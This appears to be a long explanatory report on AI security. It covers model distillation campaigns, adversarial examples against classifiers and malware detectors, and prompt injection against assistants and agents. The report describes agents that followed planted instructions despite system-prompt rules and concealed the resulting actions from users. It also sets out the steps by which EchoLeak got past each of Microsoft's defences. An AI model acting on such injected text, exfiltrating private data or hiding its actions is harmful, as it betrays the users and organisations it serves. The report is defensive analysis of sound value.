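In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar campaign of more than 100,000 prompts instructing Google's Gemini model to think in the user's language. The range of questions suggested that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's full reasoning traces. It did not name a culprit, but said that extraction attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world.

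### The September 2026 advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests, starting by late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

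| Company and its models | Period given | US models it allegedly used (examples) | Abilities it allegedly copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Reasoning, writing, legal tasks, agent functions |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, K3) | Since mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
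| MiniMax (M2) | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding, agent functions |
| Z.AI, also called Zhipu (GLM) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The companies allegedly reached these models through the providers' own interfaces, through cloud services, and through aggregators, which sell access to many models and can hide who is asking. They also used proxies called "transfer stations", which pass on requests from places where the provider does not sell its service. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, adds that central systems sent each request through whichever route was available and had quota left.

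These routes also serve many people who are not copying anything. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market whose customers in China include students, professors and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Transfer stations keep prices low by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several people, and selling records of customers' conversations to AI developers. A company that buys these records can obtain a teacher model's answers without querying the model itself.

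The agencies recommend that US companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. They also recommend that companies share intelligence so they can spot a campaign spread across several providers.

### What the providers have counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* divides the exchanges into 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic published figures for later campaigns. These figures cover periods of different lengths, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

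| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In its September report, Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying recorded conversations, and MiniMax of setting up a proxy service through a shell company to collect them. Anthropic's list of seven companies overlaps with the government agencies' list, but adds Xiaomi and SenseTime and leaves out StepFun.

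The exchange counts do not measure how much a student model learned. In one ten-day period, Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but may have used others only to answer the customer.

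### Dates that do not fit

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the release dates make the claim impossible as written.

| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 26 December 2024 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 20 January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
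| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. None of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list was on sale when DeepSeek released the original R1, a release the agencies date to early 2025. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that do not match any OpenAI release.

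The most likely explanation is careless drafting. DeepSeek kept updating both models under similar names, releasing a new R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If "R1 and V3" includes these updates and the period ran to the end of 2025, the list is possible. The agencies may well have evidence of copying and have summarised it badly.

The error matters more for their argument about training cost. They call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3. Models released in 2025 cannot have supplied data for V3, so of the listed models, only those in the GPT-4 family could support the objection.

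The entry for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to learn from it.

### How far the other evidence goes

Anthropic's case is more detailed than the government's. Anthropic describes specific instructions, pools of accounts and data pipelines, and says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. Some of the companies also used Claude to build the systems that processed Claude's answers. For example, SenseTime used Claude to write a distillation pipeline and to start and monitor training runs. This gives Anthropic evidence of what happened to the answers after they left its servers, which request counts cannot provide.

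Shared proxies make attribution harder. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it had linked to Alibaba, so an account alone does not identify the company behind a request. Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has used its findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China.

Several accusers agree, but they may not be independent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation in February, and the agencies could have relied partly on what these three companies told them. Even so, Anthropic's September report is specific enough to make it probable that several of the named companies copied models on a large scale. The evidence that distillation is the core of their work is weaker, because the accusers have published no comparison with how well those companies' models would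 perform without it.

PC Gamer reported that China's embassy dismissed an earlier White House memo about distillation as "pure slander". None of the six companies appears to have publicly answered the advisory in detail. That does not confirm the accusations, but it leaves the public without an explanation of where the companies' training data came from.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

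Google Threat Intelligence Group calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft and says it violates Google's terms of service. Breach of contract is easier to establish than theft, because the terms forbid the practice and customers agree to them.

Theft is harder to show, because the provider still has its model and sold the answers willingly. US copyright generally doesn't cover text written by a machine without a human author. Trade secret law usually allows people to study a product they obtained honestly, but not to obtain secrets by deception. The outcome of a case may therefore depend largely on whether the copier lied to get access, or used tricks to expose reasoning that the provider had hidden.

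Some of the alleged conduct would be fraud against identifiable victims, whether or not distillation itself is wrong. Anthropic says that proxy services opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and used access keys belonging to other companies. A customer who trains a small model on answers it paid for may have broken the same contract clause without doing any of this.

AI companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, and Google sells tools for it. Critics point out that the leading developers trained on other people's work without asking. Alongside Anthropic's complaint, Fortune (2026) noted that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. This history weakens any general argument that nobody may train on material without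 the owner's permission, though it does not excuse the use of stolen cards.

The dispute also affects trade policy, even if the evidence is incomplete. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said such beliefs lead Americans to see technological competition with China more as a matter of national security than of innovation.

### The November crackdown

In November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in major Chinese model releases to these measures together.

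Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but the model may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) says the company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

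These are forecasts, and several of the reports rely on the same unnamed sources. They also provide little information about how much the defences against distillation achieved. The specific explanations for the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot concern computing power, which both companies would need even with all the training data they wanted.

Earlier experience suggests that copiers adapt. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Z.AI gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, whose safeguards had spoiled the results, but its staff then turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model. Uren expected the grey market to survive anything short of an outright ban because it has so many paying customers. A provider can make copying slower and more expensive, but the copier may then switch to a competitor's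 model.

### Signs of a copier

Any organisation that sells access to its own model should watch for copying. Google gives the example of a model tuned for financial analysis, which a commercial rival might want to reproduce. The warning signs below come from the agencies' advice and the campaigns Anthropic described. These signs can all have innocent causes.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
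|---|---|
| A new account reaches its maximum usage at once | A company has moved an existing product from another provider |
| A personal subscription runs day and night | A developer has left an agent working |
| Many accounts send the same fixed instruction | They all use the same popular application |
| Requests try to reveal hidden reasoning | A developer wants to know why an answer was wrong |
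| Traffic arrives through a proxy | The user wants privacy |
| The same prompts reach several providers | A customer is comparing models before buying one |

Per-account limits catch only careless copiers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. An earlier phase, which Anthropic described in a letter to US lawmakers, averaged about 26 per account per day. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is less than many ordinary users send.

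Providers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, similar timing or the same unusual wording. Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities* reports that Anthropic built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find these links, shared technical indicators with other companies, and tightened checks on education and research accounts. Anthropic can also require users it suspects to prove their identity. Uren says grey-market agents have responded by recruiting people in low-income countries to pass those checks in person.

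### When a provider alters its answers

Altering answers to suspected copiers uses data poisoning as a defence. The agencies recommend it, and Google says its defences can degrade the performance of student models. Unlike a banned customer, who knows to appeal, someone who receives a subtly worse answer may never find out.

The danger to honest users depends on how often the provider mistakes them for copiers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 95% of copiers but also flags 1% of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest users, so more than nine in ten of the people receiving altered answers would have done nothing wrong. Relying on those answers, a programmer might put faulty code into a product, or a researcher might publish a false measurement of the model's ability.

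Altering the answers sent to a correctly identified copier can still harm bystanders. If Moonshot forwards a customer's question to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the altered answer goes back to a customer who thinks they are using Kimi. The copier may be better protected than the customer. The agencies say the Chinese companies have quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures, whereas an ordinary user has no reason to look for them.

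Other defences do less harm but affect more users. Summarising a model's reasoning makes copying less useful, but it also makes it harder for developers to see why the model went wrong. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing the instructions and messages that precede the model's reasoning in a long conversation. Honest developers sometimes edit those too, for example to remove material no longer relevant. Developers can at least see these restrictions, so they can work around them or choose another provider. A provider that alters answers should do so only when several signals give strong evidence of copying, and should keep a record so that it can warn anyone it wrongly suspected.

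A provider could mistake the manufacturer in the earlier example for someone copying its model. The company's chatbot sends the same long system prompt with every question, and its traffic would jump on the day the whole staff started using it. The company should buy access directly from the provider or an authorised cloud service, under its own name, and ask whether the provider ever alters answers without notice. It can also run the same set of questions with known answers every week, which might reveal a clear drop in quality but would probably miss a subtle one.

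## Inputs and instructions that mislead a deployed system

An attacker who can neither corrupt a model in training nor copy it can still give it input that makes it malfunction. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to an image classifier or malware detector so that the model misclassifies it. Against a language model, the attacker can use prompt injection, writing instructions that the model then follows.

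### Why a tiny change can flip an answer

A simple classifier turns its input into a score and compares the score with a threshold. Suppose a toy model looks at three brightness values and reports a stop sign whenever this score is above zero:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 0.8

For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) the score is 0.2, so the model reports a stop sign. An attacker who may change each value by at most 0.05 can reduce the score most by lowering the values with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight. The new input, (0.45, 0.65, 0.15), scores −0.1, so the model no longer reports a stop sign.

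The score fell by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3, because every change pushed it in the same direction. In general, if a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by ε × m × n. A small colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. If the weights average 0.1 in size and each value changes by 0.007, the score can move by 21. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.12, so a model can work despite ordinary camera noise and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

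Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, extended this reasoning to neural networks. Their fast gradient sign method computes the change η to add to an input x:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss of a model with weights θ when the correct answer is y. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, shows how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and ε sets the size of the step. In the toy example, the loss rises as the score falls, so the formula gives the three changes above.

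An attack that changed each pixel's brightness by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fairly large amount, made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, though people could still read them. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the attack's success to networks being too linear, meaning that they behave too much like the weighted sum in the toy model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. A typical network is made of many linear pieces joined at bends, and the experiments found more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack works whether or not linearity explains it, but a less linear model would not necessarily be safe.

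### With the weights or without them

The formula needs the model's weights, so it suits a white-box attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe three alternatives for black-box attackers, two of which depend on what the system returns. If it returns a confidence score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the input and recording how the score changes. If it returns only a final answer, the attacker can search for the boundary where the answer changes and follow it towards an input that looks innocent. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

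The third substitute is to compute the change to the input on a similar model, which the attacker trains or downloads, and then try the result on the target. These attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between answers. A provider can slow down the first two methods by hiding scores and limiting queries, but those measures do nothing against an attacker who works on another model.

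### Road signs, from the laboratory to the showroom

The best-known demonstration is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier they targeted misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that other researchers soon objected that the stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. A detector must find the sign in a whole street scene, at changing sizes and angles, whereas a classifier receives a picture already known to contain one.

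Cars on sale proved harder to attack than research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks designed to hide a sign and drove four popular recent car models past the altered signs. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. Two combinations worked every time and 28 never worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when they tried attacks built for one research model on another.

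Memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory once they had detected it, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments would hide the sign on only 35% of drives (0.9^10). Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were against a car that had it.

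If a car remembers the signs it detects, an attacker who wants it to register a sign that is not there needs only one false detection. Ten independent 10% chances would give a 65% chance of at least one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports this prediction. The researchers used an image generator to design pictures that cars would detect as signs but people mostly would not. Two commercial systems displayed the false speed limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. In a separate survey, only 21% of people thought that such a picture contained a real sign.

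An observer in the back seat judged those runs by watching the car's display, so the results do not show that either car would have braked. In a driving simulator, a fake stop sign made the vehicle stop in all ten trials. But *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks fooled the camera model more than 70% of the time and still failed to affect the full driving system. Tracking and planning software can correct the camera model's mistakes. An assessor should therefore ask for tests of the whole vehicle, with separate results for hidden signs and fake ones.

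*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026) tests a possible defence. A printed stop sign fooled a test vehicle's object detector at distances of 20 and 25 metres. A second model, which outlines each object in the picture, still detected the sign, and the disagreement between the models exposed the attack. An attacker who knew about both models could try to fool them at the same time.

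The other test, in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), used paper strips on a speed limit sign. Ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 photographs, compared with 12 of 16 for classifiers that had learned from a model trained on both images and text. The sample is small, and the attackers had not designed the strips to fool the improved classifiers.

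### Malware, phishing pages and wigs

Malware has to keep working after an attacker alters it to evade detection, so the attacker cannot change its bytes freely. Attackers commonly add harmless code from ordinary programs, fill unused space, or compress the file in an unusual way. These changes easily defeat some research models. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews one attack that fooled the classifier MalConv in 99% of cases and another that got past commercial antivirus products 48.3% of the time.

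*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found a similar gap in a larger experiment, which used five automatic tools to alter some 44,000 malicious files. EMBER, a standard research classifier, recognised 18,750 of the originals, fewer than half, and missed 98.4% of those after they were altered. A newer version of EMBER recognised 97.6% of the originals and was much harder to fool. Most of ten leading antivirus products also did well, but some less prominent products did badly.

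The researchers did not check that the altered files still ran, so the tools may have succeeded less often than reported. The antivirus products may also have been weaker than the versions customers use, which can include extra checks in the cloud. A test of the actual product is more useful to a buyer than any general figure for "AI malware detection".

Real criminals often use cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Prosecutors later said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers studying a commercial phishing-page detector examined 4,600 pages that the detector could not classify with confidence and found about 100 deliberate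 evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients.

An assessor should therefore start with simple tricks. To defend against more capable attackers, the developer can use adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test, it cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method takes extra computing power and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. Researchers have since broken many published defences by designing attacks specifically against them, so testing a new defence with old attacks gives little evidence of how well it works.

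### Why language models follow the wrong instructions

A basic weakness of language models is that they receive instructions, questions and documents in the same stream of text. Training makes a model more likely to follow the right instructions, but nothing in its structure forces it to treat the rest of the text only as information.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. An employee might tell a company chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt. The damage is greatest when the chatbot has more access than the person using it, for example when it searches an index of personnel files that doesn't keep the files' original permissions. People also use direct prompts to get around a model's refusals, and developers try to prevent this with training and filters.

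In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions where the model will read them and doesn't need access to the system itself. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025), David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden text to a CV, instructing the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never see the text.

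In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, such as an email, a calendar invitation, a web page, a code comment or the reply from a compromised connector. The attacker can then use the access of whoever is using the model, so an outsider with no account can reach files that only an employee may open. Propaganda written for chatbots to find in a web search also exploits their openness to outside text, but it works if the model accepts its claims as true, even if the model follows no instructions.

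### EchoLeak: from an email to a leaked file

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, for example about a current project, Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents. Text planted in the email instructs the model to put the most sensitive details it can see in the web address of an image. When Copilot's answer appears, the employee's software automatically requests the image, which sends the address and the data in it to the attacker's server.

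Microsoft had put defences in the way, and the researchers had to get past each of them.

| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email was worded as a request to its human reader and did not mention Copilot |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| A rule that let the page load images only from approved sites | The image address pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which would fetch other addresses on request |
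| The employee's own attention | The email told Copilot not to refer to it, so the leak looked like a broken image |

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before it became public in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 and the US national vulnerability database rated it 7.5 on the same ten-point scale.

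Before EchoLeak, Copilot had another flaw, in which an email made the assistant gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that this flaw was discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a product in use. The earlier attack required the victim to click the link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click, so even a careful employee had no chance to stop it.

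### Agents that act on what they read

An AI agent can make web requests itself, so an attacker doesn't need a trick with images. In the ShadowLeak attack, also described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to someone who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to Gmail. The agent searched the inbox for sensitive data, put the data in a web address, and visited that address. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own network logs.

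In 2026 the security company Reco tested a customer-relations agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, running on a model Reco calls Fable. The testers planted a fake "routing note" in a potential customer's record, with an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals. When a user asked the agent to draft a follow-up message to the potential customer, the agent followed the planted instruction and told the user it was checking for an existing deal. It did this even though its system prompt instructed it to treat such records as information and never follow instructions in them.

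Reco sells security products and chose this example itself, so the case is not evidence of how often such attacks succeed. It does show how convincing a hijacked agent can sound, and that a rule in the system prompt is only one more piece of text influencing the model's output.

Attackers have started using the method in real attacks. A criminal described in Anthropic's report stole keys from an AI supplier's evaluation sandbox by planting instructions in the material being evaluated. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

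Legitimate companies may also inject prompts into AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop. The requests alone don't show that any agent complied. But a list of adversaries limited to criminals, rivals and spies would omit website operators that want to identify their visitors.

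Ordinary software flaws can also give an attacker control of an agent. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agent started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that a person had made the click. Six lines of code could fake a click. The flaw would have existed even if the model were immune to prompt injection. If the user had switched on a mode that let the agent act without asking, the reading happened silently.

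### The dangerous combination

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the conditions behind EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

The manufacturer's document chatbot could easily have all three. It can read contracts and personnel files, it can find a customer's complaint that a clerk saved to an indexed folder, and it might display images from the web in its answers. The company can choose what to give up.

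| What the company removes | What planted text could still do | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Mislead the employee who asked | Answers about contracts and personnel |
| Outside content | Nothing, unless an employee pastes it in | Searches of customers' complaints |
| Ways to send data out | Mislead the employee who asked | Images and links in answers |

The last option is the cheapest for this company. The company should block every route by which data could leave, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out through a service on the approved list.

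An agent that can change things can do harm even without the data theft that the trifecta describes. In one test scenario, a planted message told an email-sorting assistant to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. ANSSI warns that, without strict separation, a compromised AI system can endanger connected systems.

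### How often the attacks succeed

That email scenario comes from a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

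In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task and was about to read one item that the participant controlled. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Some attack templates worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so an attacker can reuse one template widely.

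These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could practise before asking for a judgment, and the totals include those practice attempts. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted for judging, about 13% succeeded. Participants also knew more than most real attackers would, because they could see the whole conversation and the exact action required. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider their results an upper limit for attacks that have a single chance to influence the agent. Attackers who can send several messages and adapt to the replies might do better.

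Later tests, most of which Anthropic ran on its own models, show large improvements. VentureBeat reported February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported figures for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described in July.

| Model and setting | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, web browser (Anthropic) | Share of attacks that worked, from an automated attacker allowed 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% with no safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
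| Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | Chance of at least one success | 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th with no safeguards; 57.1% by the 200th with them |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment (VentureBeat) | Successes in 200 attempts | None |
| Opus 5, web browser (The Decoder) | Successes in 129 scenarios | None |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test (The Decoder) | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

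The gap between the two results for Opus 4.6 is far larger than the gap between most models. The setting can matter more than the model, so a supplier's best figure may not apply to the way a customer uses the model.

Even a score of zero does not show that every attack will fail. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers will also look for whatever the test left out. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods have broken defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

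### What repetition does to a small risk

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred, so the earlier calculation for repeated break-ins applies here too. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
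|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Cutting an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% is a real gain, because the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. But it doesn't help much if attempts take no money or effort. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* accordingly treats a 1% success rate against Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful remaining risk.

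However, attempts on one system are rarely independent. If one company in a group of 100 has an agent that always obeys a certain planted text, and the other 99 have agents that never do, the average success rate is 1%. Sending the text 100 times to one company chosen at random still has only a 1% chance of working, while sending it once to every company is certain to work once. The formula therefore suits an attacker who tries many targets or wordings better than one who repeats the same message.

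A single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after 24 attempts. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200, which suggests that some targets resisted almost every attempt. An assessor who has only a single-attempt rate should treat the formula's result as a warning and ask the supplier for results after many varied attempts.

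### Can anyone remove the flaw?

David C argues, by comparison with SQL injection, that prompt injection may never be fully removed. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a carelessly built website, an attacker can type a command into a box meant for a name, and the database will run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

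A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can train it to prioritize certain instructions, mark outside text as data, or use a second model to look for attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but the model still processes everything as tokens. David C is particularly wary of filters for known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the text, and of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved.

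Opus 5's results weaken this argument in practice but do not refute it. They show that training can make successful attacks rare, at least in the settings Anthropic tested. They cannot guarantee that every wording will fail, whereas the database solution can guarantee this for SQL injection. A company might reasonably accept rare failures from an agent that drafts replies but not from one that makes payments.

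The most promising defence is to limit what the system can do, whatever the model decides, rather than rely on the model to resist misleading instructions. David C recommends building these limits into ordinary software. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should be able to do no more than that person could. An agent reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the company's files until it had finished with the email.

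Other researchers have designed systems that keep more of the agent's usefulness. David C names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major works on this approach. The basic idea is to settle the actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose a clerk wants an agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to the warehouse:

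1. A planning model sees only the clerk's request, and writes out the steps: open the email, extract a date, send it to the warehouse.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
3. An ordinary program checks that the result really is a date.
4. The program sends it to the warehouse's address, which the email cannot change.

If the email also contains an instruction to send the price list to a stranger, the instruction may mislead the second model, but that model cannot act on it. The supplier can still give a false date, which no design can prevent. The agent also can't handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because it would have to take its steps from the email.

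Such limits always remove some useful functions. Reddy and Gujral point out that an assistant that ignores outside emails will miss relevant information. The limits can also contain mistakes, as EchoLeak's approved Teams service did. Most providers therefore combine several defences. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft marks untrusted text, a technique called spotlighting, and scans prompts for attacks with a tool called Prompt Shields.

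Requiring a person to approve risky actions also helps, if the request shows exactly what will happen and appears rarely enough for people to read it. The system must confirm that a person really gave the approval, and the flaw in Claude for Chrome shows that this check is easy to overlook. Logs of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use can help defenders detect attacks. An attacker will probably need several tries, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign.

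### Inputs that waste computing power

Some attackers only want to make the system slow or expensive. Vassilev and colleagues list "energy-latency" attacks, in which chosen inputs force a model to do much more work than usual. A language model generates its answer token by token, so a short question that triggers a 10,000-token answer takes roughly twenty times as much generation as one that triggers a 500-token answer. Planted text might also send an agent into a loop of searches in which each result leads to another.

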